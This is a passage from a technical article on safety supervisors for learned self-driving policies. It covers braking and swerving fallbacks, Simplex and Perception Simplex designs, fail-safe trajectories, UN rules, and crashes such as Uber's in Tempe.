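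The policy must also be able to drive from the state in which the supervisor returns control. If the policy's training episodes ended when the safety-critical areas overlapped, the supervisor should keep control until the areas have separated. To return control earlier, a designer can start some training episodes from the states in which the supervisor would hand back the car. A recurrent policy must keep receiving observations during the takeover, or its memory will reflect the traffic from before the takeover.

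## Choosing the fallback manoeuvre

After the supervisor takes over, the right manoeuvre depends on what the car can still reach. A car 20 m short of a crossing lane can give way, but for a car whose front is already in that lane, it may be safer to drive on.

### Braking, giving way and driving on

Full braking suits situations where an obstacle is in the car's own lane and there is barely room to stop. It needs no free space beside the car, and it helps even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² over the last 4 m hits the obstacle at 6 m/s, with 36% of its original kinetic energy.

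At a crossing, the car only has to stop before the other lane. If that lane is a distance s away, the required deceleration is

b = v²/2(s − vρ).

At 10 m/s and with a half-second delay before braking, a car needs to decelerate at 3.3 m/s² to stop within 20 m and at 8 m/s² to stop within 11.25 m. An early takeover therefore allows gentler braking, which gives a driver behind more time to react.

A car can no longer give way once it cannot stop before the lane. Suppose the front of a 4 m car is 1 m into a lane 3.5 m wide, and the car is moving at 5 m/s. If it starts braking at 8 m/s² after half a second, it travels another 4.1 m and stops with more than half its length still in the lane. If it keeps its speed, it clears the lane in 1.3 s, and if it accelerates at 3 m/s², it clears the lane in 1 s. So a supervisor for intersections needs at least one manoeuvre other than braking.

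### Steering around the obstacle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, calculate the time a car needs to reach the next lane as

t = √(2d/a) + ρ,

where d is the sideways distance, a the sideways acceleration and ρ the delay of the steering. At the end of this time the car is still moving sideways. If it also has to straighten out by then, the square root becomes 2√(d/a). The table compares the distances needed to avoid a parked car, for a lane change of 3.5 m, 8 m/s² of grip and a half-second delay.

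| Speed | Stopping | Reaching the next lane | Reaching it and straightening out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.25 m | 14.4 m | 18.2 m |
| 20 m/s | 35 m | 28.7 m | 36.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 71.25 m | 43.1 m | 54.7 m |

Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, but steering distance grows only in proportion to it. A full lane change takes less road than stopping above 54 km/h, or above 76 km/h if the car must straighten out in time. At town speeds, braking is usually better unless the obstacle barely sticks out into the lane. Moving 1 m sideways at 10 m/s takes 10 m of road, slightly less than stopping.

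Steering also requires a lane that the supervisor has confirmed is free. It uses tyre grip too, so a car that swerves as hard as its tyres allow cannot brake at the same time. Pek and Althoff's program therefore first checks whether braking alone is enough and evaluates swerving only if it is not.

### The nearest safe command

A supervisor can also leave the policy in charge and change only the unsafe part of its command. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built such a supervisor for TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving agent, which means that a learned model turns its camera, laser-scanner and radar data into driving commands. The supervisor is "neuro-symbolic" because explicit rules check a neural network's output.

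Four of its rules limit u, the combined throttle and brake command, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth rule limits steering at higher speeds. The basic calculation gives √(2bd), the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance d to the hazard, where b is its braking deceleration. If the car is going faster than that, the rule requires braking.

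The guard then carries out the permitted command closest to the agent's own, using the projection method that Wang and Althoff used in training. Because each rule limits only one of the two controls, the guard only has to clip each control to its limit. If the agent chooses u = 0.6 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.5, the car brakes at half strength and steers as the agent intended.

For obstacles, the guard checks a corridor around the agent's planned path, because checking a fixed box ahead of the car would also make it brake for cars parked at the kerb. The guard counts radar echoes as obstacles even if the camera software does not recognise the object. This helped when the agent drove towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road.

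Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in the CARLA driving simulator. Their main benchmark, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones. They also ran Bench2Drive, whose scenarios are very familiar to the agent.

| Test | Success without the guard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
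| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The 15% improvement in success rate reported in the abstract is relative, equal to 10.6 percentage points, and applies only to the unfamiliar scenes. On Bench2Drive, the guard made the agent fail about five times as often.

The "up to 53%" reduction in collisions is also relative and refers to collisions with pedestrians in the unfamiliar scenes. The group drove each route three times, so the percentages convert to the following numbers of runs out of 300.

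| Collision with | Without the guard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 19 (6.3%) | 9 (3.0%) |
| Other vehicles | 14 (4.7%) | 10 (3.3%) |
| Fixed parts of the scene | 45 (15.0%) | 23 (7.7%) |

More than half of the remaining collisions were with stationary objects. Braking should work best against these, so the guard probably did not detect the object or did not place it on the car's path. The drop from 14 to 10 could be chance. The figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not the group's own runs, which adds some uncertainty to the small differences.

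The guard avoided collisions but caused delays. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. When the agent planned a route into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan a better route. The simulator records this as a timeout, but on a real road the car might be stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Correcting the command therefore works well when the agent applies too much throttle, but poorly when it chooses the wrong path. The guard also relies on the agent's own perception, a weakness discussed in the next section.

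### Stored fail-safe trajectories

Like the supervisor of Park and colleagues, Pek and Althoff's keeps a safe plan in reserve. It works in cycles:

1. The car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe.
2. In each cycle, the policy or any other planner proposes a motion. The supervisor predicts every position that other road users could legally reach. It then looks for the last moment at which the car could leave the proposed motion and still avoid all of them.
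3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory: braking or swerving that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If it finds one, the car may carry out the proposed motion up to that moment, and the supervisor stores the fail-safe trajectory.
5. If it finds none, the car keeps to the plan it accepted last, including the stored trajectory at its end.

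In each cycle, the car either replaces its verified way to stop with a new one or keeps the old one, so by the same induction as before, it always has one. Park and colleagues sample plans at random, whereas Pek and Althoff use convex optimisation, which handles a type of problem that programs can solve quickly and without settling on a second-best solution.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 11.25 m to stop, and a supervisor checks its proposed motion every quarter of a second. When the car is 14 m from a crossing lane, the supervisor accepts the motion because the car will still have 11.5 m left at the next check, which is enough to stop. At 11.5 m, driving on would leave only 9 m, so the supervisor rejects the motion unless it takes the car across before anyone else can arrive. If the motion is rejected, the car brakes and stops 25 cm short of the lane. The car therefore never enters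 the zone where it can neither stop nor clear the crossing in time.

The argument holds only under these assumptions:

- **Other road users behave as predicted.** Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, widen the prediction for a driver who breaks a traffic rule, as SPOT does. But their program checked the stored trajectory against the narrower prediction, so the trajectory may no longer be safe.
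- **The sensors detect every obstacle** as soon as it comes into their field of view.
- **The car can follow the trajectory.** The brakes, the steering and the road must provide what the plan requires, or the plan must include a margin for the deviation.
- **Drivers behind keep their distance.** Within the car's own lane, the supervisor ignores following traffic because the law obliges it to stay far enough back. A rear-end crash after a fail-safe stop is therefore fully compatible with the proof.
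- **The end state is safe.** A standstill in a traffic lane may not be.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting limited guarantee "legal safety". Koschi and Althoff defend the same guarantee. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that if the safety condition is poorly defined, standing still may be the only provably safe action at an urban intersection.

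Storing the trajectory in a separate, redundant memory, as Pek, Koschi and Althoff do, also lets the car carry it out if the computer that plans new trajectories fails.

### Tests of fail-safe trajectories

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at up to 15 m/s, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the supervisor stopped it just before the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW moved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian and then stopped. Planning took 13 to 26 ms in these three cases.

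These experiments show that a real car can follow the trajectories and that the method does not depend on a sensible planner. They provide less evidence about real traffic, because the other road users were dummies or existed only in the car's computer.

The two researchers recorded four drives by a human in real traffic on a 17 km route near Munich and checked afterwards when the supervisor would have intervened. They analysed the drive with the most such interventions. The supervisor found a fail-safe trajectory in 6,056 of 6,157 checks and would have intervened in the other 101, or 1.64%.

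| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified, according to Pek and Althoff |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian stepped onto the road | 3 | Yes |
| Program did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Calculation failed although the situation was safe | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

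On this count, 47 interventions were justified and 54 were not. By a stricter standard, an intervention is justified only if the driver would otherwise have crashed. The driver evidently got through all 101 situations, so every intervention would have been false in the sense used here. The interventions were short, however. At roughly four checks per second, they add up to about 25 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified one lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. Adding right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of unjustified cases, but the supervisor would then depend on other drivers respecting those rules.

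### When stopping is the hazard

Hard braking moves part of the risk to whoever is behind. In December 2022 the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and the road user behind ran into it. In 2024 the agency investigated Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox after two motorcyclists hit the back of Zoox test cars that braked suddenly.

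Suppose one car follows another, both at 10 m/s, and the rear driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The rear driver needs a gap of 13.3 m if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², but only 8.3 m if it brakes at 5 m/s². A supervisor should therefore brake no harder than it must to avoid the obstacle, and it needs sensors that cover the road behind.

The manoeuvre that follows a stop can also do harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, as it would after a minor crash. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 6 m. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a collision.

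Pulling over is normally a sensible way to avoid blocking traffic, but here the decision was based on an incorrect assessment of what had just happened. After any contact, the safer default is to stay put until the car or a person has established that nobody is under or against it. A supervisor that always selects the roadside over the traffic lane would repeat the mistake.

Standing still is also a problem when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's robotaxis came to a standstill at some intersections. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.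 The company paused its service.

Waiting for an answer was a cautious choice for a single car, but it caused trouble when many cars asked for help at once for the same reason. If 500 cars each need one minute of help per hour, about eight employees can handle the requests when they are spread evenly, but it takes 100 if they all arrive within five minutes. A fallback that ends with a request for help therefore needs a second option in case nobody answers, such as crossing slowly when the way is clear or moving to the kerb.

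A supervisor that checks only for collisions does not check whether the car can continue afterwards. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests supervisors on a simulated car given faulty high-level commands, such as a route that skips a required checkpoint. The car completed 44% of its trips with a conventional Simplex supervisor, no more than without one. A supervisor that also predicted whether the car could still complete the trip raised this to 73%.

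### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic. It separates two kinds of fallback:

- An **emergency manoeuvre** responds to an imminent collision risk, meaning a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Its purpose is to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
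- A **minimum risk manoeuvre** follows when the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or after a severe failure. The car slows down, as a rule at no more than 4 m/s², and comes to a stop.

The 2018 intersection study also uses 5 m/s² as the cap for all cars. If its supervisor took over only once the policy's own brakes were no longer enough, every takeover would be an emergency manoeuvre by this definition.

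The regulation names several crashes that the system has to prevent. It must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes with full force, unless that car has just cut in too closely. It must also avoid a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s. For other situations, the United Nations text accepts that the system may not prevent every collision, but forbids it to switch itself off.

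A car may change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre if this reduces the risk, but normally not in the first three seconds. The lane change should not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to make such a lane change, presumably because a car standing in a fast lane is dangerous. After a collision, the system must respond as national law requires, for example by stopping.

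None of this covers an intersection. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new regulation as number 185. Its drafters use the term "mitigated risk condition" where older texts use "minimal risk condition". Under the guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but the manufacturer decides how it gets there. The car could stop in the lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

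The change of word is reasonable, since a car with a failed steering system cannot choose the least risky place in the area. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already proposed a separate term for the condition a car can reach within its constraints. But a looser term makes it easier to count a bad stop as a success. In April 2026 the engineering association SAE noted, in a proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the draft did not require manufacturers to report stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other road users on the way to them. Without such reports, regulators may learn of a poor fallback only after a crash.

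### When every manoeuvre may end in a crash

Sometimes the car ahead is too close for gentle braking and the car behind is too close for hard braking. Suppose three cars drive at 20 m/s with gaps of 15 m, and the first brakes at 6 m/s². The second starts braking 0.5 s after the first, and the third starts 1 s after the first, also at 6 m/s². If the second car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s², the third hits it at 6.3 m/s. If the second car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, all three stop 5 m apart.

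Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, study this problem for cars that exchange their speeds and braking abilities by radio. If a crash is unavoidable, they choose the braking that causes the least total harm. For a car of mass m₁ that collides with one of mass m₂, they define the harm as

H = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · Δv²,

where Δv is the difference in speed at impact. The lighter car suffers more, but the two harms always add up to Δv². By this measure, two impacts at 6 m/s, with a total of 72, are better than one at 10 m/s, which counts as 100.

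The same arithmetic applies to the choice between braking and swerving. Suppose braking leads to a certain impact at 4 m/s, with a harm of 16, while swerving avoids it but risks hitting an oncoming car at a closing speed of 20 m/s, with a harm of 400. Swerving is better only if the chance of hitting the oncoming car is below 4%. A supervisor can seldom estimate that chance so precisely in half a second, so braking in the lane is the sounder default. This is consistent with UN Regulation 157, which requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one".

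Wang and colleagues let a learned policy choose the braking, combine it with a fixed formula to make it more reliable, and report fewer and milder collisions than with the formula alone. Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for fail-safe trajectories because the planner must meet strict time limits and inspectors must be able to audit it. Their position is more convincing for a supervisor, because the supervisor exists to handle a learned policy's bad choices and a learned fallback could also choose badly.

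The harm measure also doesn't account for what the car hits, which matters at intersections. It gives an impact at 8 m/s a score of 64 whether the car hits another car's bumper or a pedestrian, although the pedestrian may die and the people in the cars will probably avoid serious injury. A designer who wants to use the measure in a city has to set a weight for each kind of road user in advance.

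## Keeping the supervisor from failing together with the policy

A supervisor cannot help if the error that misled the policy misleads the supervisor too. The usual starting point for keeping the two apart is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it has three parts:

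- **A high-performance controller** does the normal work. It may be very capable, but nobody has proved it safe. In a car, this is the learned policy.
- **A safe controller** is simple enough to analyse, and often it only brings the machine to a halt.
- **A monitor** decides at every moment which of the two is in control.

Engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the machine safe. If the monitor always switches to the safe controller before the state leaves R, the machine stays safe however badly the high-performance controller performs. An engineer can calculate such a set from the equations of motion for an inverted pendulum, one of the two machines on which Nesti and colleagues tested their design.

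The proof concerns the true state x, but the monitor has only an estimate of x from its sensors. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the designer can shrink R by ε and keep the guarantee. When the position of a car ahead is uncertain by half a metre, for instance, the supervisor brakes half a metre earlier. But no such margin helps with a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, because the estimate doesn't contain her. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe that traditional safety monitors often assume that the perception system's estimate is correct.

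### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian stands 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the perception software, which turns sensor data into a list of road users, leaves her out. The policy's input shows an empty road, so driving on has the highest Q-value. If the policy uses a confidence criterion, its ten networks all receive the same input and agree. The overlap test compares the ego vehicle's area only with the areas of listed road users, so it misses her. The fallback trajectory also avoids only listed road users, so if another hazard triggers a swerve, the car may steer at her.

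The car needs 11.25 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time. If the software adds her to the list only when she is 6 m away, the car covers 5 m during the half-second delay, brakes at 8 m/s² over the last metre and hits her at 9.2 m/s.

Most of the supervisors in the earlier sections have not faced this problem, because the simulators gave them exact positions. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built is exposed to it, because it relies on the agent's own perception for everything except its radar check.

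### What separation leaves shared

A designer can separate the supervisor from the policy at several points. Each separation removes some common causes and leaves others.

| Separate part | Protects against | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A broken or dazzled camera | Bad weather, and vans or walls that block every sensor's view |
| Perception software | A programming error or a blind spot in one network | Sensor data, and often the training data |
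| Computers and power supply | A crashed computer or a lost supply | Sensor data, and any error in software that runs on both |
| Detection method | Unfamiliar objects and wrong labels | The sensor's physical limits |

Sensors of different types fail in different conditions, so a camera backed by radar is better protected than a camera backed by a second camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Radar works much better in fog, but it is no more reliable than the others at detecting a child behind a parked van.

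Separate software helps less if it is trained on the same data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. Two networks trained on the same summer pictures may both miss them. Having several teams program the same function independently has a similar limit. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on this method because its benefit is hard to quantify.

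Nesti and colleagues ran the neural networks and the safety functions on a single chip. A program called a hypervisor divided the processor and memory between them, so a crash, a delay or a cyberattack on the neural-network side should not stop the safety functions. A broken chip or a lost power supply would still stop both. Separate computers avoid this but use more space and power.

The two systems usually still share the brakes, steering and tyres. Törngren and colleagues assume that manufacturers can protect most of these parts against faults, though not against a flat tyre, for example.

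### Detecting bare obstacles

The supervisor can also use a different method of detection. To avoid a collision, a car has to know that something is in the way, but not what it is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues, 2022) expresses this mathematically. Whether a route is free depends only on the union of the areas that obstacles occupy, so the car need not tell the obstacles apart. The paper also reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In each, the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

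Their supervisor uses lidar and an older geometric algorithm without any learning. A lidar sends out beams at different heights. On flat ground, a line from one beam's point of impact to the next is level, but where the beams hit an obstacle it rises steeply. If the slope changes by more than 10° between neighbouring points, the algorithm counts the upper point, and those above it, as an obstacle. The supervisor then works as follows:

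1. It compares these obstacles with the objects that the driving software reports.
2. For each obstacle missing from the software's list, it calculates the region that the obstacle could reach before the car can stop.
3. If that region overlaps with the car's positions along its planned path, the supervisor applies the emergency brake.

This is an overlap criterion like the one from 2018, but the obstacle's area comes from a detector separate from the driving software. Because the algorithm is simple, the group could prove how tall an obstacle must be for certain detection at a given distance. That distance limits the speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, the highest safe speed is

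v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The simulation used a lidar with 32 beams, a braking deceleration of a = 7.5 m/s² and a delay of L = 0.01 s. For the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The formula implies a stopping distance of 21 m at that speed, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 m. The 0.01 s delay is optimistic, since the algorithm took 40 ms on a small vehicle computer with a dense scan, and brakes need time to respond. With the half-second delay from the earlier examples, the limit falls to 14.4 m/s.

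A finer lidar helps a great deal. For the 64-beam sensor in a public set of Waymo recordings, the calculated minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the 75 m range. Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from these recordings, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The group inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or offset from it, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. The result is encouraging, but the count includes the same vehicles in successive frames, so it represents far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

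The group then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle that its driving software failed to report. They varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the distance from 10 to 100 m. Below the calculated speed limit, the results were identical to those of a car that braked immediately. Above it, the supervisor still prevented some collisions, but fewer than immediate braking did.

The proof covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. It also requires obstacles to reflect the laser light back to the sensor, which very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces may not do. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would reach 10 m and the speed limit would drop to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, it would reach only 1 m, but its lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 m away, so the method could not work.

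Perception Simplex has another gap when the driving policy is learned. It brakes only for obstacles missing from the driving software's list, so it does nothing if the policy has correctly located an approaching car and pulls out in front of it anyway. The 2018 policy failed in this way, even though it had exact positions for every car. Perception Simplex can therefore supply obstacles to an overlap supervisor, but it can't replace one.

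### Using the learned model inside the supervisor

A supervisor that detects only obstacles brakes for many things that a driver would pass. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce this by passing information both ways between the supervisor and the driving software. When the supervisor rejects an action, it sends the obstacle's position to the driving software and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The supervisor also uses the learned model's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

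Safety engineers normally forbid the second link, because it lets an unproved component influence the proved one. The paper allows it if the borrowed output neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, but an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a fault there could cause errors in both detectors at once.

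The group tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. To imitate the model missing an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. Each figure below is out of ten runs.

| Result | Model alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane: collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
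| Obstacle in the lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Lane information removed most of the needless stops, although ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. TransFuser++ cannot accept an obstacle's position as external input, so the group tested replanning separately with a different planner. With the obstacle in the lane, that planner completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough. Nobody has yet tested both links in one system.

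The safety proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and it gives no protection when lane detection fails. Bansal and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But their definition of independence only rules out one function feeding the other, and still allows a common source to feed both. TransFuser++ derives its lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data within one trained model. If glare on a wet road corrupts both outputs, the model misses a pedestrian, and the supervisor may place her in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the old one when lane and obstacle detection fail together, and their guarantee does not cover that case.

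### Faults in the supervisor itself

A supervisor can also fail unnoticed during normal driving. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the supervisor therefore sends the main driving system a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the main system brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The signal shows that the supervisor is running and that its self-checks have found no fault, but a supervisor with an undiscovered blind spot would keep sending it.

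The supervisor in this design has its own reliable sensors, similar to those used for emergency braking in ordinary cars. One part monitors the main system, while another constantly prepares a safe manoeuvre so that the supervisor can take over at once. The supervisor also receives the main system's list of objects and planned path, which help it find inconsistencies. However, a supervisor that relied on the list would miss any objects the main system had left out.

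Törngren and colleagues worked out which system should detect which faults while the car is driving. The main system and the supervisor each check themselves for hardware and software faults, and each can detect when the other fails. Neither is responsible for detecting common-cause faults. Only good design can prevent these, because if a fault disables both systems, neither can detect it. The group left open whether the supervisor should compensate for the main system's limited perception. Simpler, more cautious perception might detect a pedestrian the main system missed, but its false detections would create new dangers.

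Duplicating the whole driving system does not solve the problem. Two copies share the same design errors, and two different systems need a rule for when they disagree.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

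| Seconds before impact | Uber's software classified her as | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
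| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alarm and a plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A supervisor that treated every object as able to move would not have depended on these classifications.

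When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from her. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. The operator received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If even that could not prevent it, the car would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

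The limits were also too low. Uber allowed braking at up to 7 m/s², but the deceleration could grow at only 5 m/s³, so reaching that limit took 1.4 seconds. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard half a second after the software recognised the emergency, it would have reached her at about 12 m/s. It hit her at 17.4 m/s, with more than twice the kinetic energy.

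The Volvo had its own emergency braking system with a separate radar and camera, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the computer was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, this system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. The results still suggest that a separate supervisor already in the car could have prevented the death.

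According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), Uber had turned off emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report attributes the one-second pause to Uber's concern about false alarms. Uber had turned off Volvo's system because it conflicted with Uber's own. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's command should take priority.

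The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was the last layer of protection, and she had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Uber's concern about needless braking was understandable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though not necessarily because the test car had braked needlessly. But false interventions can indirectly cause deaths by leading people to delay, restrict or switch off the supervisor before it is needed.

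After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's system on. Engineers moved Uber's radar to another frequency and set a priority rule for the brakes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph (72 km/h).

### How current systems are arranged

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, broadly follows the Simplex pattern. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end AI system that does the core driving and a parallel classical system that adds redundancy and limits. Mercedes-Benz uses DRIVE AV in the CLA, where the driver has to supervise. According to eeNews Europe, the same arrangement is also used in a version of the Mercedes S-Class intended for robotaxi and chauffeured services. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the classical system a "safety-certified perception and planning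 stack", so that system has its own perception software. NVIDIA does not explain on that page which system prevails when the two disagree, or whether they use separate sensors.

Waymo's supervisor itself uses AI. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes. The layer combines fixed physical limits and traffic laws with reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

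It is unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes one foundation model whose outputs include both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer uses these signals, an error in the common model could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo may give the layer other inputs, and the cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which makes them less likely to miss something completely. But neither of the two posts specifies whether "independent" means a separate program, separate sensors or something in between.

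Some competitors rely more heavily on a single model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems but does not say whether they run a separate check on the output. A Waymo vice president told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, but Axios points out that it would also benefit if regulators adopted its standards.

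### Simple or capable

Engineers can analyse a simple supervisor. The proof for Perception Simplex gives a speed, an obstacle height and a list of conditions, and an inspector can check each of them. A method without learning is also unlikely to fail in the same situations as a neural network.

A simple supervisor cannot tell which obstacles matter. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency brake that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A plain laser sensor cannot distinguish the two, so the car would have to stop for everything. Camera images contain the necessary information, but interpreting them takes machine learning, which nobody can fully verify. In the CARLA results, the simple supervisor completed only one route in ten past an obstacle that was not in the way. After Tempe, we should not expect a company to leave such a supervisor at full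 strength.

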